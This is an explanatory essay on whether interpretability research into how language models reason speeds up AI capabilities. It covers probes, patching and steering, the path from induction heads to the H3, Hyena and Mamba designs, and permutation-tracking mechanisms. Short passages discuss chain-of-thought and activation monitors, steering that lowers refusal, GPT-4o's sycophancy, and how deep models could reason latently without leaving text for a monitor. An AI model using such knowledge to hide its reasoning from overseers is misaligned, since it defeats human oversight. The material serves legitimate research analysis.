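# Capabilities spillover from interpreting how language models reason

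## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a trained neural network's outputs. Training sets a network's billions of numerical parameters but leaves no description of what they do, so researchers must work that out afterwards. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A growing part of it concerns how these models reason, including how they track a changing situation, prepare for later steps, and backtrack after mistakes.

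Some of the findings have two different uses. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a small classifier reading a model's internal numbers could often tell whether an intermediate answer in that reasoning was correct, sometimes before the answer was complete. An overseer could use the classifier to flag cases where the text looks confident but the internal signal points to an error. A developer could use it to stop the model as soon as it has a correct answer, which saves computation. Zhang and colleagues built the early-stopping version. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, propose both uses for a classifier that predicts which answer a model will end up giving.

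Capabilities spillover is an improvement in what AI systems can do that results from research done to understand them or make them safe. For example, anyone who learns how a model keeps track of a situation can use that knowledge to check the tracking or to build a model that tracks better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists both monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and improving how models are trained and run among the field's aims. Deciding which improvements count as spillover requires a separate test. The larger question is whether findings about state tracking, planning and self-correction mainly make models better at reasoning or safer.

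### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. One version of Meta's Llama, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for non-experts to experiment on such models. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

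Each layer changes the vectors in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position, the model assigns weights to the positions it can read from and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The second is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the information at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Both steps add their output to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Setting aside some rescaling, the activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that attention and the perceptrons have added so far. Experimenters can therefore add a vector of their own, which is how steering works.

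After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Each run produces only one token, so the software appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

Information in a transformer can move in only some directions. Through attention, a position can read from itself and earlier positions but not later ones, and information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose layer 30 computes an intermediate result at some position, and the parameters needed for the next step are in layer 5. Layer 5 at the following position cannot read the result, because it reads only the output of layer 4. Layers 31 and above can read it, but they may not have the parameters for the next step. When each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the steps need successively higher layers, and a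 long enough calculation runs out of them. This is an example of a bottleneck, a specific feature of a model's design or learned computation that limits how well it reasons.

A language model can pass a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones by writing it down. Once the model has produced a token that carries the result, that token enters at the first layer on the next run, and every layer can work on it. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as the model's working memory and points out that, in a standard transformer, it is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. A model can carry out a shorter series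 entirely in its activations, which is called latent reasoning. A model may also write out steps it didn't need, so a chain of thought does not by itself show that the answer depended on it.

### State tracking, planning and self-correction

Much of what a language model does is recall. It continues "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" because training has stored the link between the Colosseum and Rome in its parameters. The reasoning functions discussed here produce results that depend on the specific text the model is given, so its parameters don't already contain them.

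State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation as each new input changes it. In the fairground trick with three cups, for example, a ball starts under the left cup, and the operator swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right ones. The ball is now on the right. If the operator had made the same two swaps in the opposite order, it would be in the middle, so the watcher has to track the order of the swaps as well as which ones took place. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, study language models on a general version of this task, with a set of objects and a series of rearrangements. Each rearrangement is an action, and the state is the result of applying all the actions so far in order, so each new state follows from the previous state and the latest action. Following a conversation, finding one's way, reading computer code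 and playing a board game also require state tracking.

Planning means computing a representation of a later step that then shapes the steps leading to it. A driver who moves into the left lane two streets before a left turn is planning, because the upcoming turn is the reason for the lane change. A language model plans if, while it produces one token, its activations already contain information about a later token and that information influences the current one. Evidence of planning has to show both the information and its influence. A model may produce text that ends well by choosing one locally sensible word at a time, without planning. And a later word may be so predictable from the context that a researcher can read it off the activations even though it has no effect on the words before it.

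Self-correction means detecting that an earlier step may be wrong and revising it. For example, someone adding up a restaurant bill notices that the total is lower than the price of one dish, and checks the sum. A transformer that generates text in the ordinary way cannot erase a token it has produced, so it can only revise a step by writing more text. This visible revision is called backtracking. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) gives "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me check" as typical cues. A model could write "Wait" out of a habit picked up in training, even if nothing in its activations marks an error. Its activations could also contain a sign of an error that never leads to a revision.

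### Probes, activation patching and steering

Researchers look for these functions by reading a model's activations and by interfering with them. Lincroft and colleagues say the first method shows what the model represents and the second shows what it uses.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read particular information from a model's activations. To build one for the cups, a researcher would run a model on many sequences of swaps, record the activation at a chosen layer after the last swap, and label each recording with the ball's true position. The model stays fixed while the classifier is trained. The simplest form, a linear probe, multiplies the activation h by a set of learned weights w and adds a constant b, so that w·h + b gives a score for one position of the ball. If the scores identify the right cup on sequences held back from training, the activation contains the ball's position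 in a form the probe can read. Zhang and colleagues use the same method with a different label. They cut the written working into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, have a second language model mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier on the activation at the chunk's last token.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the classifier may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the ball's position. A powerful classifier can also calculate the position itself from other information in the activations. To check for this last problem, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and counting as evidence only the margin by which the real probe outperforms it.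 A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form too complex for a simple classifier to read.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher replaces the activation with one from another run or another layer and observes what changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation contained enough information to produce the difference between the two answers.

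The result of such an experiment depends on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping activations between the English prompt about the Colosseum and its Italian translation would show where the model stores the language of the text, but would reveal little about landmarks. To study state tracking, Li and colleagues change the first rearrangement in a sequence so that the final order is different. They then copy activations from the original run into the altered one and measure how far the prediction returns to the original answer, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a full return.

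The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into an intact run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Suppose that either of two components can supply the ball's position. Corrupting one leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supplies the position, so testing each in turn would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Restoring either one in a corrupted run would bring the answer back. If the model needs both components together, the restoration test is the misleading one, because restoring one alone has no effect even though corrupting either breaks the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. A component that carries the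 ball's position across three cups may play no part when the text describes a chess game.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs, to change its behaviour. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. A common way to obtain v is to average the activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over matched texts that do not. If the first set contains requests that a model refuses and the second contains similar requests that it answers, researchers can add the resulting vector to make refusal more likely or subtract it to make refusal less likely. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as v, which lets researchers test whether the direction the probe reads affects the model's output. If adding the direction for "left cup" makes the model answer "left", then that direction influences the answer,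 but the test does not show how. Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may shift several things at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, and that a vector found on one task or model may fail on another.

### What people build with the findings

One capability use is steering for accuracy. A developer who has found a direction connected with better reasoning can add it to the model's activations while the model runs, without retraining. Architecture design is slower. Developers identify a bottleneck, such as the upward-only flow of information in a transformer, and change the design to remove it, but they then have to train a new model from scratch. Probes that stop a model early are somewhat different, since they reduce the compute that existing reasoning takes. They are now common enough that the survey *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026)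 treats classifiers that read activations as a separate family of methods.

The main safety use is monitoring, which means checking a model's text or activations while it works to detect errors or unwanted behaviour. Korbak and colleagues describe a text monitor, an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. An activation monitor runs a probe during generation, so it can in principle detect latent reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

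Monitoring and steering require different evidence. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a probe for monitoring may be acceptable even if it tracks only a correlate of what it is meant to detect, provided the correlation holds on the inputs where the probe will be used. Steering requires evidence that the model uses the feature being changed, because changing a correlate the model does not use won't change its answers.

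## What counts as capabilities spillover

The definition of capabilities spillover covers lower costs as well as new abilities, because the same budget then pays for a larger model or a longer input. The hard part is deciding whether an improvement really results from research on understanding or safety. Engineers draw on many earlier findings at once, and a new design can resemble a finding that its designers never used. Four tests make the definition precise enough to apply:

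1. Use: the developers used the finding when they made the improvement.
2. Timing: the improvement would not have come as soon without the finding.
3. Comparison: the improvement beats what developers get from ordinary methods, such as prompting, more training, or fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples.
4. Reach: the improvement ends up in systems that people use.

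A finding that passes the use and timing tests has caused an improvement, though possibly a tiny one. The comparison and reach tests concern the size of the effect. If a well-worded prompt raises accuracy as much as a steering vector does, the vector gives developers no new ability, and a method that is never used outside the laboratory has no effect on the public. The timing test includes the words "as soon" because many teams work on the same problems and would probably have found most improvements eventually. A finding that brings an improvement forward by two years has still had an effect.

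Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a related standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward goals outside interpretability, and they count as actions only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. This standard comes close to combining the use and timing tests. They also argue that interpretability methods should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with one another. They cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability techniques.

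Actionability is broader than spillover. A probe that helps an auditor catch a deceptive model is actionable, but its benefit is to safety. Actionability also comes in degrees. Orgad and colleagues grade work by how concretely it specifies an action and how much evidence supports that action, so a detailed proposal that nobody has tried gets some credit, even though it passes none of the four tests.

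Such a proposal does show dual use, meaning that a finding could serve both capabilities and safety. The probe that detects correct intermediate answers could serve both as soon as it worked, but it saved no computation until somebody used it to stop a model early. Almost any accurate account of how a model reasons might help someone improve the model, so a count of dual-use findings would include most of the field's work.

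Spillover also differs from an intended gain, such as when a team studies a model's activations to raise its accuracy and succeeds. A single chain of work can contain both, because the team may have borrowed its techniques from safety research. When engineers use a finding from a safety paper to design a faster model, their own project is ordinary capabilities research, and the spillover is whatever part of the result depended on the paper.

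Credit to an interpretability finding in a paper's introduction is weak evidence that the work depended on it. Authors may cite the finding because it gave them the idea, because it explains afterwards why the idea works, or because reviewers expect the citation. Telling these apart requires looking at how the designers used the finding, for instance whether it determined which components they built or which experiments they ran.

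### The induction head

The best-known candidate for spillover starts with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a mechanism that lets a transformer repeat patterns from earlier in a text. They present mechanistic interpretability as a possible way to address language models' safety problems, so their work has the kind of purpose the definition requires.

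The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own learned weights. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story introduces "Mira Kovac" and mentions "Mira" again a page later, and each name is one token. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Kovac" carries a record that "Mira" preceded it. When the model reaches the second "Mira", the induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token. That position holds "Kovac", which the head copies, making "Kovac" more likely as the next token.

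The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. It also works for names the model has never seen. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, which memorised phrases can't help predict.

Their larger claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens, in 34 transformers at many points during training. The ability appeared abruptly early in training, as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of this jump changed too. They also disabled attention heads in more than 50,000 experiments. They rate the evidence as strong and causal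 for small models that have only attention layers, and as medium and correlational for large models.

That weakness matters less for spillover than for the science. An engineer can base a useful test of new designs on the mechanism even if large models also learn from context in other ways.

### From the finding to new architectures

Attention compares every position with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models, a kind of linear recurrent network, instead carry a fixed-size memory from token to token and update it linearly. In the basic form, x_i = A·x_{i−1} + B·u_i, where x_i is the memory, u_i is the current input, A determines what the memory keeps and B determines how new input enters. The computation grows roughly in proportion to length, but in 2022 these models still predicted text worse than transformers did.

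To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested models on two small artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), citing Olsson and colleagues for the argument that variants of these tasks underlie most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence, and the second time the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" returns. A two-layer attention model scored 100% on both. Gated State Spaces, an existing state space design, scored 6.8% on the induction task, where guessing gets 5%, and 78% on associative recall.

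Fu and colleagues concluded that existing designs lacked two abilities: storing a token based on what came just before it, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They built a layer called H3 to supply both. One memory shifts its contents by one place at every step, which keeps the latest tokens available. Another can hold information for the rest of the sequence. Multiplications between the memories and the input act as gates. In the example, when "2" arrives, the shifting memory holds the "a" that preceded it, so a gate lets "2" into the long-term memory. When "a" returns, another gate releases the "2". H3 scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on associative recall. H3 clearly passes the use test, because the tasks determined what went into the layer.

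*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach. It describes its test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and makes them harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Poli and colleagues used the results to choose between versions of Hyena's main component, a long convolution, which combines earlier inputs using learned weights that depend on how far back each input is. On associative recall over 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. The ranking of designs on the small tasks also agreed with their ranking on The Pile, a large collection of real text, which suggests that the tasks were a useful guide for choosing designs.

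The influence on Mamba, a later state space design, is harder to isolate. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, name the induction task as one of two that shaped their thinking. The other, selective copying, requires a model to remember certain tokens scattered at irregular intervals and ignore the filler between them. Earlier state space models can't do this well because they apply the same A and B to every token, whether it is a name or an "um". Gu and Dao made several of the parameters depend on the current token. In the simplest case the update becomes

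h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_{t−1} + g_t·x_t,

where h is the memory and g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token x_t. A value near 0 leaves the memory as it was, and a value near 1 overwrites it. Adding this selection mechanism to an older model raised its accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%. After training on induction sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba also solved sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other model in the comparison coped with more than twice the training length.

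Orgad and colleagues write that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's selection mechanism. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from both the induction heads and selective copying tasks. But they also prove that the equation above, the gate of older recurrent networks, is a special case of their mechanism, and they chose parts of their design because of that connection. Selective copying was itself adapted from a standard memory test. Mamba therefore passes the use test, but induction heads were one influence among several.

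### Timing, comparison and reach

The papers suggest that some of this progress would have come anyway. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to work from 2016, six years before the paper on induction heads, and they took H3's multiplications from linear attention, an existing cheaper approximation of attention. Gu and Dao explain that researchers had tried special cases of selection before Mamba. Most state space models kept their parameters fixed because parameters that change with each token rule out the convolution method that made training fast. Knowing how a transformer copies a name does not help with that problem, which Gu and Dao got round with an algorithm that uses the fast memory on graphics processors.

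On the other hand, Olsson and colleagues gave engineers a reason to think that a toy recall task mattered for real language, and H3 appeared a little over nine months later. The finding plausibly directed the search and saved some time, at least for H3. We can't observe how 2022 would have gone without the induction-head paper, so the timing test relies on judgement here.

The comparison test is more informative because Fu and colleagues trained several model designs, each with about 125 million parameters, on the same amount of text. They report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

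| Design | No attention layers | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6, so H3 on its own did worse than the transformer but came much closer to it than its rival did. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the transformer by 1 point, and Gated State Spaces, which had done little better than chance on the induction task, beat the transformer by 0.8. The redesigned layer therefore made a large difference in models without attention, but a difference of only 0.2 points in models with two attention layers.

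Hyena and Mamba did better against transformers, though at small sizes. Hyena, from Poli and colleagues, matched the perplexity of a 355-million-parameter transformer with about 20% less training computation. Mamba's 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on a set of language tests, ahead of 59.1% for Pythia, an open transformer of the same size, and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large. Mamba only matched the strongest transformer recipe that Gu and Dao knew of, in models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters. It also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. None of these comparisons isolates how much research on induction heads contributed to the architectures' advantages.

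People concerned about AI safety noticed H3 early. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, judged that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The author still became more worried about publishing interpretability research, because the case showed that understanding models can lead to capability advances. One commenter replied that they knew of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. The commenter cautioned against taking much comfort from this, because so few proposed improvements of any kind last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

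H3 was overtaken within a year, when Gu and Dao reported that Mamba scaled better than every other attention-free model in their comparison. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba scored 63.3% on the language tests, against 58.0% for a hybrid H3 of nearly the same size. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how such models learn from context, describes Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, as the state of the art among selective state space models, and in 2026 Orgad and colleagues still used Mamba as their example of interpretability shaping new models. Mamba's standing within this family of designs does not amount to wide use, however, and nearly all leading language models are still transformers. H3 does poorly on the reach test. Mamba's result is still undecided, and even if it clearly passed, it would still be unclear how much credit belongs to induction heads.

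### How often findings lead to improvements

One well-known case is weak evidence of how common spillover is. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider pattern in research on language processing. They built a citation network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cited, and the works that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted several hundred influential papers by topic and type of contribution.

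Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas. To separate deep influence from passing mention, Mosbach and colleagues used a label from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, which marks some citations as highly influential. Among papers from outside interpretability that were highly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability works, more than 33% proposed new methods. But of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. The researchers conclude that the most influential research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

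The 33% figure covers only papers that had already drawn heavily on ten exceptionally successful works, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary finding leads to a new method. A new method may also perform worse than a good prompt or never be used outside the paper that proposed it. The figure is therefore not a rate of spillover, and it is relevant only to the use test.

The study's definition of its subject is also broad, covering any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside. For example, some of the new methods for reducing bias built on datasets that test models for stereotypes, which involve no study of internal computations. But the starting set leaves out the main machine-learning conferences and Anthropic's online articles, where the induction-head paper appeared. The study therefore counts a good deal that isn't mechanistic interpretability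 and misses some of the work most likely to affect architectures.

Its survey comes closer to applying the timing test. Most respondents agreed that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been possible without interpretability and analysis research, but slower. People who worked in the area rated its effect lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know its limits better or because outsiders have read only its most successful papers. Of the respondents, 63% called the research very important for work on reasoning, while 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. PhD students made up 41.3% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research, so the survey provides little evidence about the teams that build commercial systems.

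In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), who works at Stanford, gives interpretability much more credit for advances in capabilities. He credits the discovery of induction heads with better state space models, including H3, and argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. One of his examples is the long study of attention, which he says led to many fundamental improvements. This work included research on attention sinks, tokens that attract a great deal of attention whatever their content, and outlier values, a few activations far larger than the rest. Another example is how transformers represent token order. Researchers found limits in the early method, which gave each position a fixed code, and developed replacements that helped make today's very long inputs possible.

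Potts accepts that much of this analysis was informal and relied on intuition and trial and error, but he insists that it is still interpretability work. Counting it adds many successes, some of which easily pass the reach test because current models depend on them, but it adds far fewer spillovers. An engineer who examines position codes because a model fails on long documents is trying to improve the model from the start, so the improvement is intentional. To count as spillover, it would have to depend on something researchers had learned while trying to understand models or make them safe, and Potts does not sort his examples by purpose.

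Potts writes that he still has no success story in which interpretability made AI safer, but his broad sense of the term would give him one. OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By his account, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, traced its causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. He does not credit interpretability because, as far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or set of activations. But he counts free-form analysis as interpretability when it improves capabilities, as with better position codes, so he should count it for the GPT-4o repair too. Under the narrow sense, he has induction heads and a few other examples for capabilities, and none for safety.

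## How transformers track state

An induction head helps a model find an answer that already appears in the text, but in state tracking the answer may not appear there. For example, a text may list eight swaps of three cups without stating where the ball ends up, so the model has to work that out from all the swaps. Researchers have studied how transformers do this mostly on small artificial tasks, because in those tasks they know the correct state after every step and can look for it in the activations.

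### Permutation tracking as a model problem

The usual task is permutation tracking, the general form of the cup game. The model reads a series of permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed set of objects, and gives the order after each one. With five or more objects, this task is as hard as any in a large family of state-tracking problems, because researchers can translate the others into it.

One problem in the family is simulating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for each input symbol that determines the next state. For some automata, this is already a permutation problem. A light switch, for example, has two states, and each press swaps them. But a reset button sends every state to the same one, which no permutation can do. Automata like this must first be converted to Boolean expressions, which combine true and false statements with "and", "or" and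 "not". Such an expression can be true exactly when the automaton ends in a given state, and David Barrington showed in 1986 how to turn the expression into permutations of five objects.

In Barrington's translation, a chosen permutation stands for "true" and no change stands for "false". The sequence for "A and B" applies A's permutation, then B's, then undoes A's, then undoes B's. If A is false, A's two steps do nothing and B's two cancel out, so every object ends where it began. The same happens if B is false. If both are true, and the order of the two permutations affects the result, the objects end up rearranged. With five objects, that rearrangement can stand for "true" inside a longer expression. With fewer than five, expressions nested deeply enough leave every object where it began even when they are true, so "true" can't be distinguished from "false".

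More familiar problems have the same structure. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a series of twelve chess moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. So a model that reads only the start and end squares of each move must be able to track permutations to know the final position in every game. Following a story in which five people keep trading coins is just as hard.

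### Combining steps in pairs

Suppose the cups in the cup game are swapped eight times: left–middle, middle–right, left–right, left–middle, middle–right, left–middle, left–right, left–middle. Someone watching a ball that starts on the left updates its position after each swap: middle, right, left, middle, right, right, left, middle. They need the result of each update to make the next one.

An associative scan avoids the wait by combining the swaps themselves. Swaps 1 and 2 together move a ball from left to right, middle to left, or right to middle. A computer can work this out without knowing where the ball is, so it can combine swaps 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8 at the same time. It then combines the results in the same way.

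| Round | Swaps covered | From left to | From middle to | From right to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 3–4 | right | left | middle |
| 1 | 5–6 | middle | right | left |
| 1 | 7–8 | right | left | middle |
| 2 | 1–4 | middle | right | left |
| 2 | 5–8 | left | middle | right |
| 3 | 1–8 | middle | right | left |

Three rounds give the same answer as eight updates. The method works because permutations are associative, so they can be grouped differently as long as their order stays the same. Each round doubles the number of swaps covered, so 100 swaps take seven rounds and 1,000 take ten.

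In an idealised transformer, each round takes one layer. If h_{t,l} is the activation at position t after layer l, the rule is

h_{t,l} = h_{t−2^(l−1), l−1} · h_{t,l−1},

where the dot means "followed by". At position 8, the first layer brings in swap 7, the second brings in the combination of 5 and 6 from position 6, and the third brings in the combination of 1 to 4 from position 4. Most of these activations hold no state at all. They hold a rule for getting from one state to a later one, so a researcher who probes the early layers for the ball's position will usually not find it.

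In a second mechanism, the model first computes the parity of the final arrangement. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible arrangements. After eight swaps of three cups, for instance, only three of the six arrangements remain possible. Parity is easy to compute because the order of the steps doesn't matter. The model only has to count the odd permutations, which takes a few layers however long the sequence is. It then uses a scan to choose among the remaining arrangements.

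### What trained models learn

Li and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some pretrained on language and some not. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and trained the models to predict the state after every step. They checked for four candidate methods: updating the state step by step, computing everything at once in a fixed number of layers, using the associative scan, and computing parity before the scan.

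Each method should produce a different pattern across layers. If a model updates step by step, the share of states that a probe can read should grow by the same amount at each layer. If it computes everything at once, the share should reach its maximum within a few layers. If it uses a scan, the share should roughly double at each layer, which is what Li and colleagues found. Their patching results were also consistent with a scan. The higher the layer, the longer the opening stretch of the sequence they could restore without effect, because the information in it had already moved to later positions. They found no evidence for the step-by-step or all-at-once methods.

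The models fell into two groups, though. In the first, the probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all, while in the second they could read it early. On the three-object task, a probe at around the second layer of a model in the second group gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the activation contained only the parity. These models also had attention heads that favoured odd permutations. The strongest did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the first group exceeded 6%.

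Both groups were almost perfectly accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Models that used the scan alone generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full state right, which suggests that the second stage was the fragile one. Li and colleagues caution that the traces are necessary for each mechanism but don't prove that it is present, and that the real computation is probably messier than the idealised rule.

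The researchers could also predict which mechanism a model would learn. Models that ended up with the parity mechanism learned the parity of all 100 states before they learned the states themselves, while the others improved on both together. This difference appeared early enough that the researchers could classify later models after 10,000 training steps. Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and changing the order of the training data could be enough to change which one a model learned. Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had been pretrained on language, and the parity mechanism if they had not.

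Knowing this, Li and colleagues could choose which mechanism a model learned. Models trained on parity first learned the parity mechanism, even the pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain scan. Pretraining from scratch on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together always led to the plain scan, while documents of random permutations had no effect. On this task, understanding the mechanism gave the researchers a way to get the more robust of two solutions. This is a small capability gain, though prompting or additional training might achieve as much on tasks that people care about.

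### Why fixed depth is a limit

A model that updated the state one swap at a time would need a higher layer for each new state, so a 12-layer model would run out of layers after about a dozen swaps. The scan needs only seven rounds to cover 100 swaps, but a long enough sequence would still require more layers than a model of any fixed depth has.

A cleverer method is unlikely to avoid this limit. Merrill and colleagues draw on a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems suited to extremely parallel computation, in which the number of successive stages doesn't grow with the length of the input. They extend the result to Mamba and similar state space models. Tracking five objects over sequences of any length is almost certainly not suited to such computation, though this depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. But a fixed number of layers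 is enough, in principle, to track three objects over sequences of any length.

The hard cases need more layers as inputs get longer, but the number grows slowly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that about log n layers are enough to recognise any regular language in inputs of length n. A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton can identify, so the result covers every state-tracking problem with a fixed number of states. Earlier work reached a similar result with a scan, but it needed different weights for each input length and an unusual kind of transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal use one fixed set of layers and repeat some of them more often for longer inputs.

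Their construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for an input of n symbols if the layers may differ from one another, so doubling the input length requires four more layers. They calculate that a 32-layer model can handle up to 107 symbols and an 80-layer model about 440,000, but rounding the logarithm up, as the formula requires, lowers these limits to 64 and about 262,000. Other ways of adding computation are less efficient. Width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n, and a chain of thought would need more than about log n steps.

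This result also matters for oversight. A model has to use written text to work through a long enough series of dependent steps, but if it can combine the steps in pairs, the series may need to be very long before it has to write anything down. A deep model could in principle track thousands of changes without writing any of them down for a monitor to read.

### What can be constructed may not be learned

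The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results fitted the line d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the sequence length, with r² = 0.93. On this line, a 6-layer model can handle about 23 permutations and a 24-layer model about 310. Widening the models helped far less, with each doubling of width adding only about seven permutations. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes these experiments as a sign that depth growing with the logarithm of length may be necessary in training as well as sufficient in theory.

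Other results are less encouraging. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tested a task with 60 possible states that highly parallel circuits can solve at a fixed depth, but their transformers still needed more layers as the sequences grew. Either transformers can't express the fixed-depth solution or training doesn't find it. Li and colleagues' three-object models suggest the second explanation, because they learned a scan even though a fixed-depth method exists. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), transformers that learned to compose permutations of five objects appeared to learn a largely separate solution for each sequence length. If so, a model's success at one length is poor evidence that it will succeed at another.

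### When step-by-step tracking is a shortcut

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on short chains of additions and subtractions, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The model had to give the last value without writing out the others. When the equations always came in the order of calculation, it was 100% accurate on chains of up to five steps, the longest in its training data. Its accuracy was 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven.

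The internal evidence suggested real step-by-step reasoning. In patching experiments, the influence of an early number moved diagonally, to later positions and higher layers. Lin and colleagues then changed two numbers so that an intermediate result stayed the same, and the effect of patching faded once the model had computed that result. This means the later steps used the result rather than the numbers behind it. When the researchers prevented each step from reading the one before, the model lost its ability completely.

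They then trained a model on the same equations in shuffled order, and accuracy on five-step chains fell to about 40%. The model had learned to skip the intermediate values and chain the numbers, which in the example above gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This fails if the second equation is b = 3 − a, because subtracting a variable reverses the sign of everything that went into it, and the model had no working method for such cases. On five-step problems in random order, it scored 90% when no equation subtracted a variable, 9% when one did, and 3% when two did.

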